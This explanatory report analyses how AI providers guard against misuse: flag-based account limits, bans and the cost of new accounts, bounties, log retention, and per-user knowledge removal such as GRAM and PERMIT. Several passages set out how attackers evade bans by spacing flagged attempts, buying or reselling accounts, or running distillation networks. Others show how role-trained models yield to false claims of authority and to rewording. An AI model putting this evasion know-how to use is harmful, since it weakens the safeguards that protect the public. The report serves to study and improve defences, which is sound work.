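In June 2026, OpenAI also described extra checks for accounts that had recently sent many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology. The checks could run on everything such an account sent to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, even unrelated questions. They had no fixed length because new risky activity extended them. OpenAI said that once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, the checks could follow an account between ChatGPT and Codex. This would stop flagged users from avoiding the checks by switching products, but a programmer's security work in Codex could also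 slow down unrelated chats in ChatGPT. Users who didn't want to wait could retry with the less capable GPT-5.6 Luna, which didn't use the extra checks.

By the end of July, the updated version of OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned the account-level checks. It is unclear from this change whether OpenAI had stopped using them.

Honest users can avoid further flags only if they know what caused the first. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer complains about a warning received during ordinary software work. The reply to the appeal named neither the prompt nor the rule. This is one person's account, but anyone in that position would risk more flags by continuing to work the same way.

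### Trust signals and charges at Anthropic

A user's record can also count in their favour, as with the trust signals mentioned earlier. Anthropic doesn't list these signals. If a long clean history is one of them, honest regular users benefit, but their accounts also become more valuable to anyone who wants to steal or buy one.

Anthropic's charges for refused requests discourage repeated attempts without Anthropic needing to know who is making them. In June 2026, Anthropic did not bill for refusals that came before any output or count them towards the customer's rate limit, the number of requests a customer can send in a given time. Anthropic now counts every refusal towards that limit and, as described earlier, bills for early refusals in three categories, including biology.

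The charge alone probably does little to deter someone sending short requests. Because the model has written nothing, the user pays only for the text sent. At a made-up price of $10 per million tokens, 10,000 refused requests of 400 tokens each would cost $40. If each request carried a long conversation of 100,000 tokens, the same number would cost $10,000. The charge therefore has more effect on attacks that need long inputs, while the rate limit also slows short ones.

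Honest users also bear some of the cost. If a biology request triggers a fallback, the user pays for the refused request as well as the weaker model's answer.

### Why counting flags misjudges professionals

Suppose a provider restricts any account with three or more flags in its last 20 requests. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of honest requests, independently each time, the chance that an honest user reaches three flags is:

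1 − [0.995²⁰ + 20 × 0.005 × 0.995¹⁹ + 190 × 0.005² × 0.995¹⁸] ≈ 0.000134

The terms in brackets are the chances of no flags, one flag and two flags. About 134 honest users in a million would reach the limit. Someone whose requests the filter flags half the time would have a 99.98% chance of reaching it, so the rule seems to separate the two groups very well.

This check works only if the provider counts flags over a limited number of recent requests. If old flags never expired, about 88% of honest users would have at least three after 1,000 requests, and the provider would mostly be restricting its heaviest users.

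The larger problem is that wrongful flags cluster among people who work on sensitive subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5 launched, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw it fall back on about 8% of tasks in a general test, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic has since narrowed the biology filter, but virologists will still trigger it far more often than novelists.

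Suppose all the wrongful flags fall on the 2.5% of users who work in security or biology, and that the filter wrongly flags 20% of their requests. The average rate of wrongful flags across all users is still 0.5%. But about 79% of these professionals would reach three flags within 20 requests. In a million users, that is almost 20,000 honest people, roughly 150 times as many as before.

If there are also 100 attackers, practically all of them reach the limit. They make up about 43% of the accounts over the limit when honest professionals' flags are independent, but only about 0.5% when the flags cluster. In the clustered case, a provider that automatically banned everyone over the limit would ban about 200 honest professionals for each attacker.

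The provider could raise the limit to eight flags. In this example, that would reduce the number of honest users over the limit to about 800, but it would also miss 13% of the attackers and let the rest make more attempts before losing their accounts. The provider would do better to expect more flags from people whose profession it has verified, and to have staff review an account before banning it.

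OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes such a review for violent content. When automated systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff examine the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time before deciding on a ban, which the user can appeal. Human review suits a penalty as serious as a ban, but it would be too slow for deciding whether to show each answer.

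### Bans and the price of a new account

The argument for bans is that even an unreliable monitor can stop a project that needs many answers. Suppose someone needs 100 answers to build a biological weapon, and the monitor has only a 5% chance of catching each request. If the catches are independent and the first one leads to a ban, the chance of completing all 100 requests is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the same monitor were used only to filter individual outputs, it would miss about 95 of the 100 requests.

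The provider has to check identities so that a banned person can't simply return under another name. An identity check also lets the provider give the police a real name in serious cases, which makes each attempt riskier for the attacker. Staff would read only the most suspicious requests and confirm the misuse before banning anyone.

The argument holds only if the project needs many answers. If five were enough, the monitor would catch the attacker only about 23% of the time. The catches must also be independent, since an attacker who finds a disguise the monitor always misses can keep using it. Even with independent catches, if 200 people tried separately, the chance that at least one would finish is about 70%. A provider that saw several serious attempts would therefore have to tighten its monitoring or close the service.

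In cybercrime, unlike in biology, much of the harm comes from making many ordinary attacks easier to carry out. A provider may be able to tolerate more misses before the total harm becomes large. But it can't easily demand a passport from everyone who uses a general model to write code, so its bans are easier to get around.

New accounts are the main weakness of bans. If an attacker needs *N* flagged attempts, each account survives *k* flags, and a new account costs *a*, the attacker's total cost is roughly:

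cost ≈ (*N* / *k*) × *a*

For example, if a provider allows three flags per account, a user who makes 300 flagged attempts needs 100 accounts. These cost $500 at $5 each, but $50,000 if an identity check raises the price to $500 each. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a lone novice with less than $30,000, who couldn't afford that. But if the provider allows eight flags per account to avoid banning professionals, the cost falls to about $19,000, which some such novices could pay.

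An attacker can also avoid a ban by spreading attempts over time. If flags expire after a week and the third active flag triggers a ban, someone who stops at two flags each week can keep the account indefinitely. Making 300 flagged attempts would take 150 weeks with one account, or 15 weeks with ten.

Clymer and colleagues propose measuring how much time bans add to attempts to get past the filters. In their plan for a hypothetical developer, the main group of testers keeps its accounts while trying to get past the filters, because constant bans would interrupt the work and make the results erratic. A separate group measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks. The developer adds that time to the main group's total for every ban it would have received, and uses the combined figure to estimate how many people would give up before getting the help they wanted.

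Large networks can obtain accounts in bulk. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. They had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of around 670 per account. One reselling network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

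These companies were collecting training data, and many of their requests could have looked harmless on their own. The case therefore shows how many accounts a well-funded group can get, but not how many it would need to find a gap in a filter. A lone attacker is unlikely to run such a network but may be able to share its accounts through a reseller, in which case the price *a* is only the reseller's fee.

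Anthropic traced the campaigns through links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and internet addresses. If the provider can link accounts this way, banning one can expose the others, and a new account is of little use without its own payment method and connection. Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts.

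Bans can also fail to keep out individuals. DW reports that OpenAI banned an account eight months before its owner killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. OpenAI later acknowledged that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. It had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but the company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public. In April, OpenAI said that when a user commits a bannable offence, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

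### Bounties and rapid fixes

Bans make it harder to find a gap in a filter, and rapid fixes shorten the time a gap stays useful. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of methods that worked across a whole restricted subject. If a skilled person needs 50 hours to find a method that earns the top reward, that works out to $520 an hour.

A bounty has to compete with what criminals would pay. Anthropic planned to monitor black markets and reconsider its rewards if bypass methods sold there for more. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer should also buy a method when its price falls to what a novice might pay. This would help the developer fix the weakness that the method exploits, but it would also reward the sellers.

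After a report, Anthropic could retrain its classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two. Deploying it could still take days, and fixing a flaw in the system's basic design could take weeks or months. Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known bypass method would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days.

This would seriously hinder someone who needs advice over several weeks and has to keep finding new methods, but it would do much less to stop someone who could ask everything in an afternoon. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker when a small amount of help would be enough.

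Rapid fixes can also hurt honest users. In the retraining experiment described earlier, false positives on hard biology questions rose to 21.5%. If the filter independently flagged each of a biologist's requests at that rate, the chance of at least three flags within 20 requests would be about 84%. A provider that tightens its classifier quickly should therefore check whether its limits on flags still make sense.

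Anthropic also runs larger classifiers after the user has received the answer. These can be more accurate than the live filter because they can take longer to run. They can't block the answer, but they can identify an account that got past the filter. Anthropic planned to run them on the bounty programme too. Its participants are known to be trying to get past the safeguards, so Anthropic could measure how often the monitoring catches those who succeed.

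### The privacy cost of keeping records

To count flags, a provider needs to store only the account, category and time of each one. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even for business customers whose messages it has agreed not to store. But a reviewer can't tell from the count alone whether ten flags came from ten different projects or ten edits of one question. Without the messages' text, the reviewer also can't clear an honest user.

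The 30-day retention that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 was a change for organisations whose messages it had not kept before, under an arrangement called zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the change with the example of attacks that send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. By default, the company's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept.

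A 30-day record works well against someone who retries hundreds of times in a day, but less well against a slow attacker. Someone who spread 60 unflagged requests evenly over six months would have only about ten on record at any time.

Banks, healthcare companies and other regulated businesses found the requirement difficult because they handle confidential material. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced the system mentioned earlier, which keeps the records in the customer's cloud and lets the customer hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for signs of serious misuse and stolen logins over a rolling period and sends alerts to the customer, without anyone at Anthropic having to read the messages.

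Customers then have to investigate the alerts themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This works poorly if the customer is the one misusing the model. Anthropic may also find it harder to link one attacker's accounts at several companies if each customer's records stay separate.

Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026. Until it was ready, the company let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention, accepting the monitoring gap that its 30-day rule was meant to close.

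OpenAI previewed a similar system in August. As *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it, the customer controls either the storage or the encryption keys, and automated checks look for patterns across related interactions. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to restrict the customer, so it doesn't depend on dishonest customers to report themselves. But an honest customer who wants to appeal may have to show OpenAI the confidential messages the system was meant to protect. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not yet check the claim that nobody at OpenAI reads the messages, because the company had not published the technical details.

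These arrangements are for organisations. Anthropic already stored the conversations of people on its consumer plans, and OpenAI allows trained reviewers to read flagged ones. Reviewers may never see most people's conversations, but because flags cluster, they are much more likely to read those of a security researcher or biologist.

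## Limiting what the model itself can say to each user

An output filter leaves the model able to write the restricted answer. Anthropic's public model Fable, for example, has the same virology knowledge as Mythos, which is limited to vetted users. If the filter misses a single answer, some of that knowledge can reach the public. A provider could instead change what the model can write for each user, and so rely less on the filter.

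### Separate models for separate groups

The most direct way to limit what a model can say to each user is to train a separate model for each group of users. For example, a developer could remove all virology papers from the training text, train the public's model on the rest, and train a second model on the full text for vetted laboratories. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* calls this data filtering and uses it as the gold standard, because users can't extract knowledge that a model never learned.

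However, every combination of permissions needs its own training run. Four restricted subjects, each either allowed or not, make 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes even two runs as prohibitively expensive for a frontier model.

An option that takes less compute is to train one general model without the restricted text and then train a small add-on for each subject. LoRA, the most common kind of add-on, leaves the general model unchanged and adjusts only a small set of extra weights. The provider can then attach a virology add-on, for example, only for users with permission.

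### How GRAM works

The technology company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, developed a method that builds the removable parts into the model from the start. It is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, and works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer sorts the restricted text by subject and adds a small group of neurons for each subject to every layer of the network. The rest of the network is the core.
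2. When the model trains on general text, the core learns as usual. Some of the time, one randomly chosen group is also switched on, so that the core learns to work with or without it.
3. When the model trains on restricted text, such as a virology paper, the core and the virology group predict the next word together. The virology group always learns from the result, while the core is frozen part of the time. The other groups are off.
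4. When the model is in use, the provider keeps the groups that the user has permission for and removes the others.

If *h* is the input to a layer, its output for user *u* is:

core(*h*) + Σ *m*(*i*, *u*) × group*ᵢ*(*h*)

Here *m*(*i*, *u*) is 1 if the user has permission for subject *i* and 0 otherwise. This rule does not depend on what the user types. A fallback has to detect a virology request before passing it to a weaker model, whereas GRAM makes the model itself weaker at virology whether or not the request is detected.

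Freezing the core more often makes removal cleaner, but it also makes the model worse at the subject when the group is on. In the experiment with real dual-use text, the core also learned from about half of that text. Anthropic's summary describes a simpler version in which only the matching group learns from restricted text.

### The three experiments

The researchers scored each model by how far through its training an ordinary model, trained on all the text, had to get to predict text about a subject equally well. A score of 1 means the model did as well as the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means it did as well as the ordinary model halfway through training.

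The first experiment used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and bygone eras, got their own groups in a model with 26 million parameters. The researchers also attacked each model by fine-tuning it (training it further) on a small sample of the removed stories. For comparison, they tested MaxEnt, an "unlearning" method meant to erase a topic from a finished model.

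| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA add-ons | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores for removed topics look high because children's stories have so much in common. A model that has never seen a story about aliens can still predict most of the words in one. The useful comparison is between GRAM and the filtered models, whose scores are nearly identical in every column. MaxEnt's score of 0.98 after the attack shows that it had mostly hidden the topics instead of removing them.

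The second experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and real text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject made up only about 0.25% of the training text. GRAM again performed about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of their training compute. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as they did, as did LoRA.

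GRAM did better than LoRA when the researchers switched on several subjects at once. With all four groups on, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology group alone, even though it was never trained with more than one group on. Combining four LoRA add-ons made the model worse at every subject. The claim that one GRAM model can replace 16 filtered ones is based on this result, but the main tests covered only six of the 16 combinations (no groups on, each group alone, and all four on).

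GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training text, the score on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Those two methods treat unlabelled text as general, so the core learns any virology in it. GRAM switches on every group for unlabelled text, and the group that already specialises in virology seems to absorb most of the new virology. But the researchers removed the labels at random. In practice, a developer would be most likely to miss unusual texts, and GRAM may handle those less well.

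The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout, and the gap between kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew. Larger models also recovered less of the removed subject after fine-tuning, but this is partly because the attacker's sample stayed the same size. The sample equalled about 20% of a subject's training text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

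### What GRAM leaves unresolved

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The test models were all small by current standards, and none had been through the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. That training could strengthen or weaken the separation between subjects.

The scores are also a very indirect measure of harm, because they show how well a model predicts the next word of a virology paper, not whether it could help someone with a laboratory protocol. Although the gap with ordinary models of the same size widens with size, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A large enough model might therefore be dangerous in virology even without its virology group.

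Some knowledge may be impossible to separate. Much of virology is also cell biology and chemistry, so a core that keeps those subjects keeps part of virology too. Moving them into the restricted group would make the public's model worse at ordinary science. Each group also covers a whole subject, so removing one weakens harmless answers along with dangerous ones. Wybitul's framework needs much finer categories. GRAM's separation still worked with 20 story topics, but the removed topics' scores rose somewhat as the same amount of text was divided among more groups.

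A user could also supply the missing knowledge, for example by pasting virology papers into the conversation. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, who developed GRAM, reply that the company running the model can monitor pasted material, and that the model needs far more computation to work everything out from it. This is a reasonable answer, but monitoring brings back a filter, this time on the user's request.

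Finally, a model without its virology group still answers virology questions, and its answers may sound confident but be wrong. The provider would have to tell users which subjects are switched off. Otherwise it would be silently weakening answers, which Anthropic had to stop doing in Fable 5.

### Models trained to respect roles

Employers face a similar problem with confidential information, which a chief executive may see but an intern may not. One approach is to train the model to refuse when the user's role doesn't permit an answer.

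*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to restrict a model's answers according to the user's role: small classifiers that grant or deny access, larger language models trained to do the same, and language models trained to answer or refuse by themselves. The tests used made-up organisations with 20 roles each. Software put the user's role in front of every request, where the user couldn't edit it.

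The best models that only decided whether to grant access were right about 90% of the time. The models that answered requests themselves were right 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, and answered between 24% and 50% of the requests they should have refused. Most of them reliably refused requests from roles outside the organisation, but they refused only 50% to 76% of requests from employees who asked for something above their level.

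False claims of authority, such as a user saying they are the chief executive, also caused the models to make mistakes. One of the larger access-deciding models handled 70% of such requests correctly, and 87% after training on similar examples. Almheiri and colleagues didn't test how to add or change roles after training, which any employer would need to do often.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) used databases, where one can check exactly whether a user is allowed an answer. The model had to turn a question into a database query, or refuse if the user's role didn't cover the tables and columns the query needed. The table shows the F1 scores for refusal of three designs based on Mistral-7B, a small model. Training used only examples based on Spider, the first set of databases.

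| Design | Spider | BIRD, with larger databases |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides and writes the query | 60% | 55% |
| One model writes the query and a second checks it | 87% | 82% |
| One model, trained on examples of the rules | 93% | 66% |

The trained model performed best on the kind of database it was trained on but lost most of its advantage on other kinds, while the separate check still performed well. Longer access rules made every design less reliable. On BIRD, the trained model's score fell from 77% with short rules to 55% with long ones. Klisura and colleagues conclude that sensitive data needs an external check as well as a model trained on the rules.

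For databases, an ordinary program can do that check instead of a language model. The researchers used one to work out the correct decisions, and a company could use a similar one to block forbidden queries. Dual-use questions are harder to check because no list of columns determines which sentences about a virus are too dangerous.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Removing knowledge from a model doesn't help if the restricted information is in a document the model has just been given. For example, a hospital's assistant might have a patient's whole record in its input while answering an accountant who is allowed to see only the bill. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes.

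They first compared the model's activity with and without instructions describing the user's permissions. Most of the difference lay along very few directions. In one model, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of it. PERMIT therefore changes the activity only within a small space of this kind. If *h* is the activity in a layer, *R* picks out the chosen directions, and *W* and *b* are small sets of numbers learned for each permission level, the new activity is:

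*h* + α*R*ᵀ(*WRh* + *b* − *Rh*)

The part in brackets is the difference between the target activity along those directions for this user and the current activity. The strength α sets how much of that correction to apply. The original model stays frozen.

The test used medical, financial, logistics and personnel documents, with four permission levels for each. Without restrictions, 97% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers contained forbidden information. Written instructions reduced this to 9%, and PERMIT reduced it to zero in the test, with almost no loss of accuracy on permitted information. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 42% with instructions and 2.5% with PERMIT. When users pretended to be administrators, Llama's rate was 14% with instructions and 1% with PERMIT.

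PERMIT adds less than 0.002% to the number of parameters and very little delay. But it needs careful tuning, since a weak correction leaks information and a strong one also suppresses permitted information. A second version, which can only weaken each direction, still leaked in 11% of Qwen's answers. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they tested only fixed prompts, so an attacker who adapts to the defence might get more information out. Deleting the forbidden fields before the model reads the record is safer where a hospital can do it, because the model then has no forbidden information to leak.

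### Steering each word by the user's preferences

A bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology applies control during writing to a user-set filter. Coroi (2026), in *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, gives each user a set of weights for six kinds of toxicity, such as insults, profanity and attacks on identity. At each step, the model proposes its 20 most likely next tokens, and a classifier scores how toxic each would make the text. The system then lowers the chance of each token *v*:

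log *P*(new) = log *P*(original) − α Σ *w*(*c*, *u*) × *T*(*c*, *v*)

*T* is the token's toxicity score in category *c*, *w* is the user's weight for that category, and α sets the overall strength. A user who hates insults but doesn't mind swearing would see fewer insults and about as much swearing as before.

Coroi tested three versions on Llama 3.1 8B, using people's past ratings of chatbot answers. The first always steers, the second doesn't steer for tolerant users, and the third steers only when a token exceeds the user's usual limit. These versions reduced the gap between an answer's toxicity and the level the user had accepted before by 21%, 19% and 15%, respectively. But the gap was already tiny, and always steering reduced it from 0.011 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change many readers might not notice.

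The evidence that the steering was personal is also modest. The reductions had a median similarity of 0.845 to the user's own weights, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.765 to a random other user's weights, so most of the effect was the same for everyone. A fourth version, which tried to learn the right strength for each prompt, failed with new users. Coroi attributes this to the data, in which people had rated answers mainly for helpfulness. No one asked users whether they preferred the steered answers.

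Steering can also change what an answer claims. When asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, the original model emphasised conquests and terrorism, while the steered one wrote about compassion and tolerance. Coroi presents this as a success for a user sensitive to attacks on identity. But two users who ask the same factual question could get different accounts of the world without seeing that the system had changed anything.

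### Which methods withstand rewording and rewinding

The main difference is whether a model lacks the knowledge or has learned to withhold it. A model that has only learned to refuse can still produce the full answer, and the user needs just one wording or one random sample that elicits it. The role-trained models would be weak against both rewording and resampling, since they wrongly answered at least about a quarter of forbidden requests without any retries.

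If the model lacks the knowledge, rewording a request can't extract it. Retrying produces more guesses, and the user has to know the subject already to recognise a good one. Suppose a protocol depends on ten details and the model guesses each correctly one time in four. All ten would be right in about one draft in a million, and the user couldn't tell from the drafts which one it was. By contrast, a user who gets past a filter receives the best answer the model can write.

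Separate filtered models should therefore be the hardest to get around, with GRAM close behind. GRAM's core learns something from restricted text, so its protection depends on how much of that knowledge remains. Splitting a request into smaller ones wouldn't recover the missing knowledge, though the model would still help with ordinary laboratory skills. Nobody has yet tested GRAM against people who reword or retry, but its resistance to fine-tuning is encouraging, because fine-tuning can bring back hidden knowledge more effectively than anything a chat user can do.

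PERMIT falls in between. Users can't prompt their way around the correction, because the system applies it whatever they type, but the model still receives the forbidden text, so repeated attempts could make an otherwise rare leak likely. Coroi's method always picks the highest-ranked token, so an unchanged request should produce the same answer each time. A reworded request could still get past its classifier, but users who chose the filter have little reason to try.

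### Cost and flexibility compared with an external filter

| Approach | Main extra cost | Restricting a new subject or role | Changing one user's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| External filter | A classifier running alongside the model | Retrain the classifier or edit its policy | Change a threshold |
| Separate models | A training run for each combination | Train more models | Switch models |
| GRAM | About 6% more parameters for each subject | Train the whole model again | Switch groups on or off |
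| Role-trained model | Fine-tuning on examples for every role | Fine-tune again | Change the role label |
| PERMIT | A tiny set of weights for each permission level | Train another set | Switch sets |
| Toxicity steering | Writing speed roughly halved | Add a category to the classifier | Change the user's weights |

The GRAM figure is for the 800-million-parameter model, where four groups increased what the provider has to store by about a quarter. Training it took the same amount of compute as training an ordinary model.

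An external filter's greatest advantage is that the provider can change it after the model is trained. If researchers discover that a seemingly harmless area of chemistry is dangerous, a company can retrain its classifier within hours, but a GRAM model's core will already have learned that chemistry. An external filter can also guard a model that another company built. GRAM suits subjects that are known in advance to be dangerous, change slowly and matter to few users. Advanced virology fits that description better than cybersecurity, because many programmers need some knowledge of cybersecurity.

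GRAM also depends on the same user checks as verified access. Once the provider switches on the virology group for a laboratory, someone with a stolen login or a scientist with bad aims can get that knowledge too, so the laboratory's accounts would still need an output filter.
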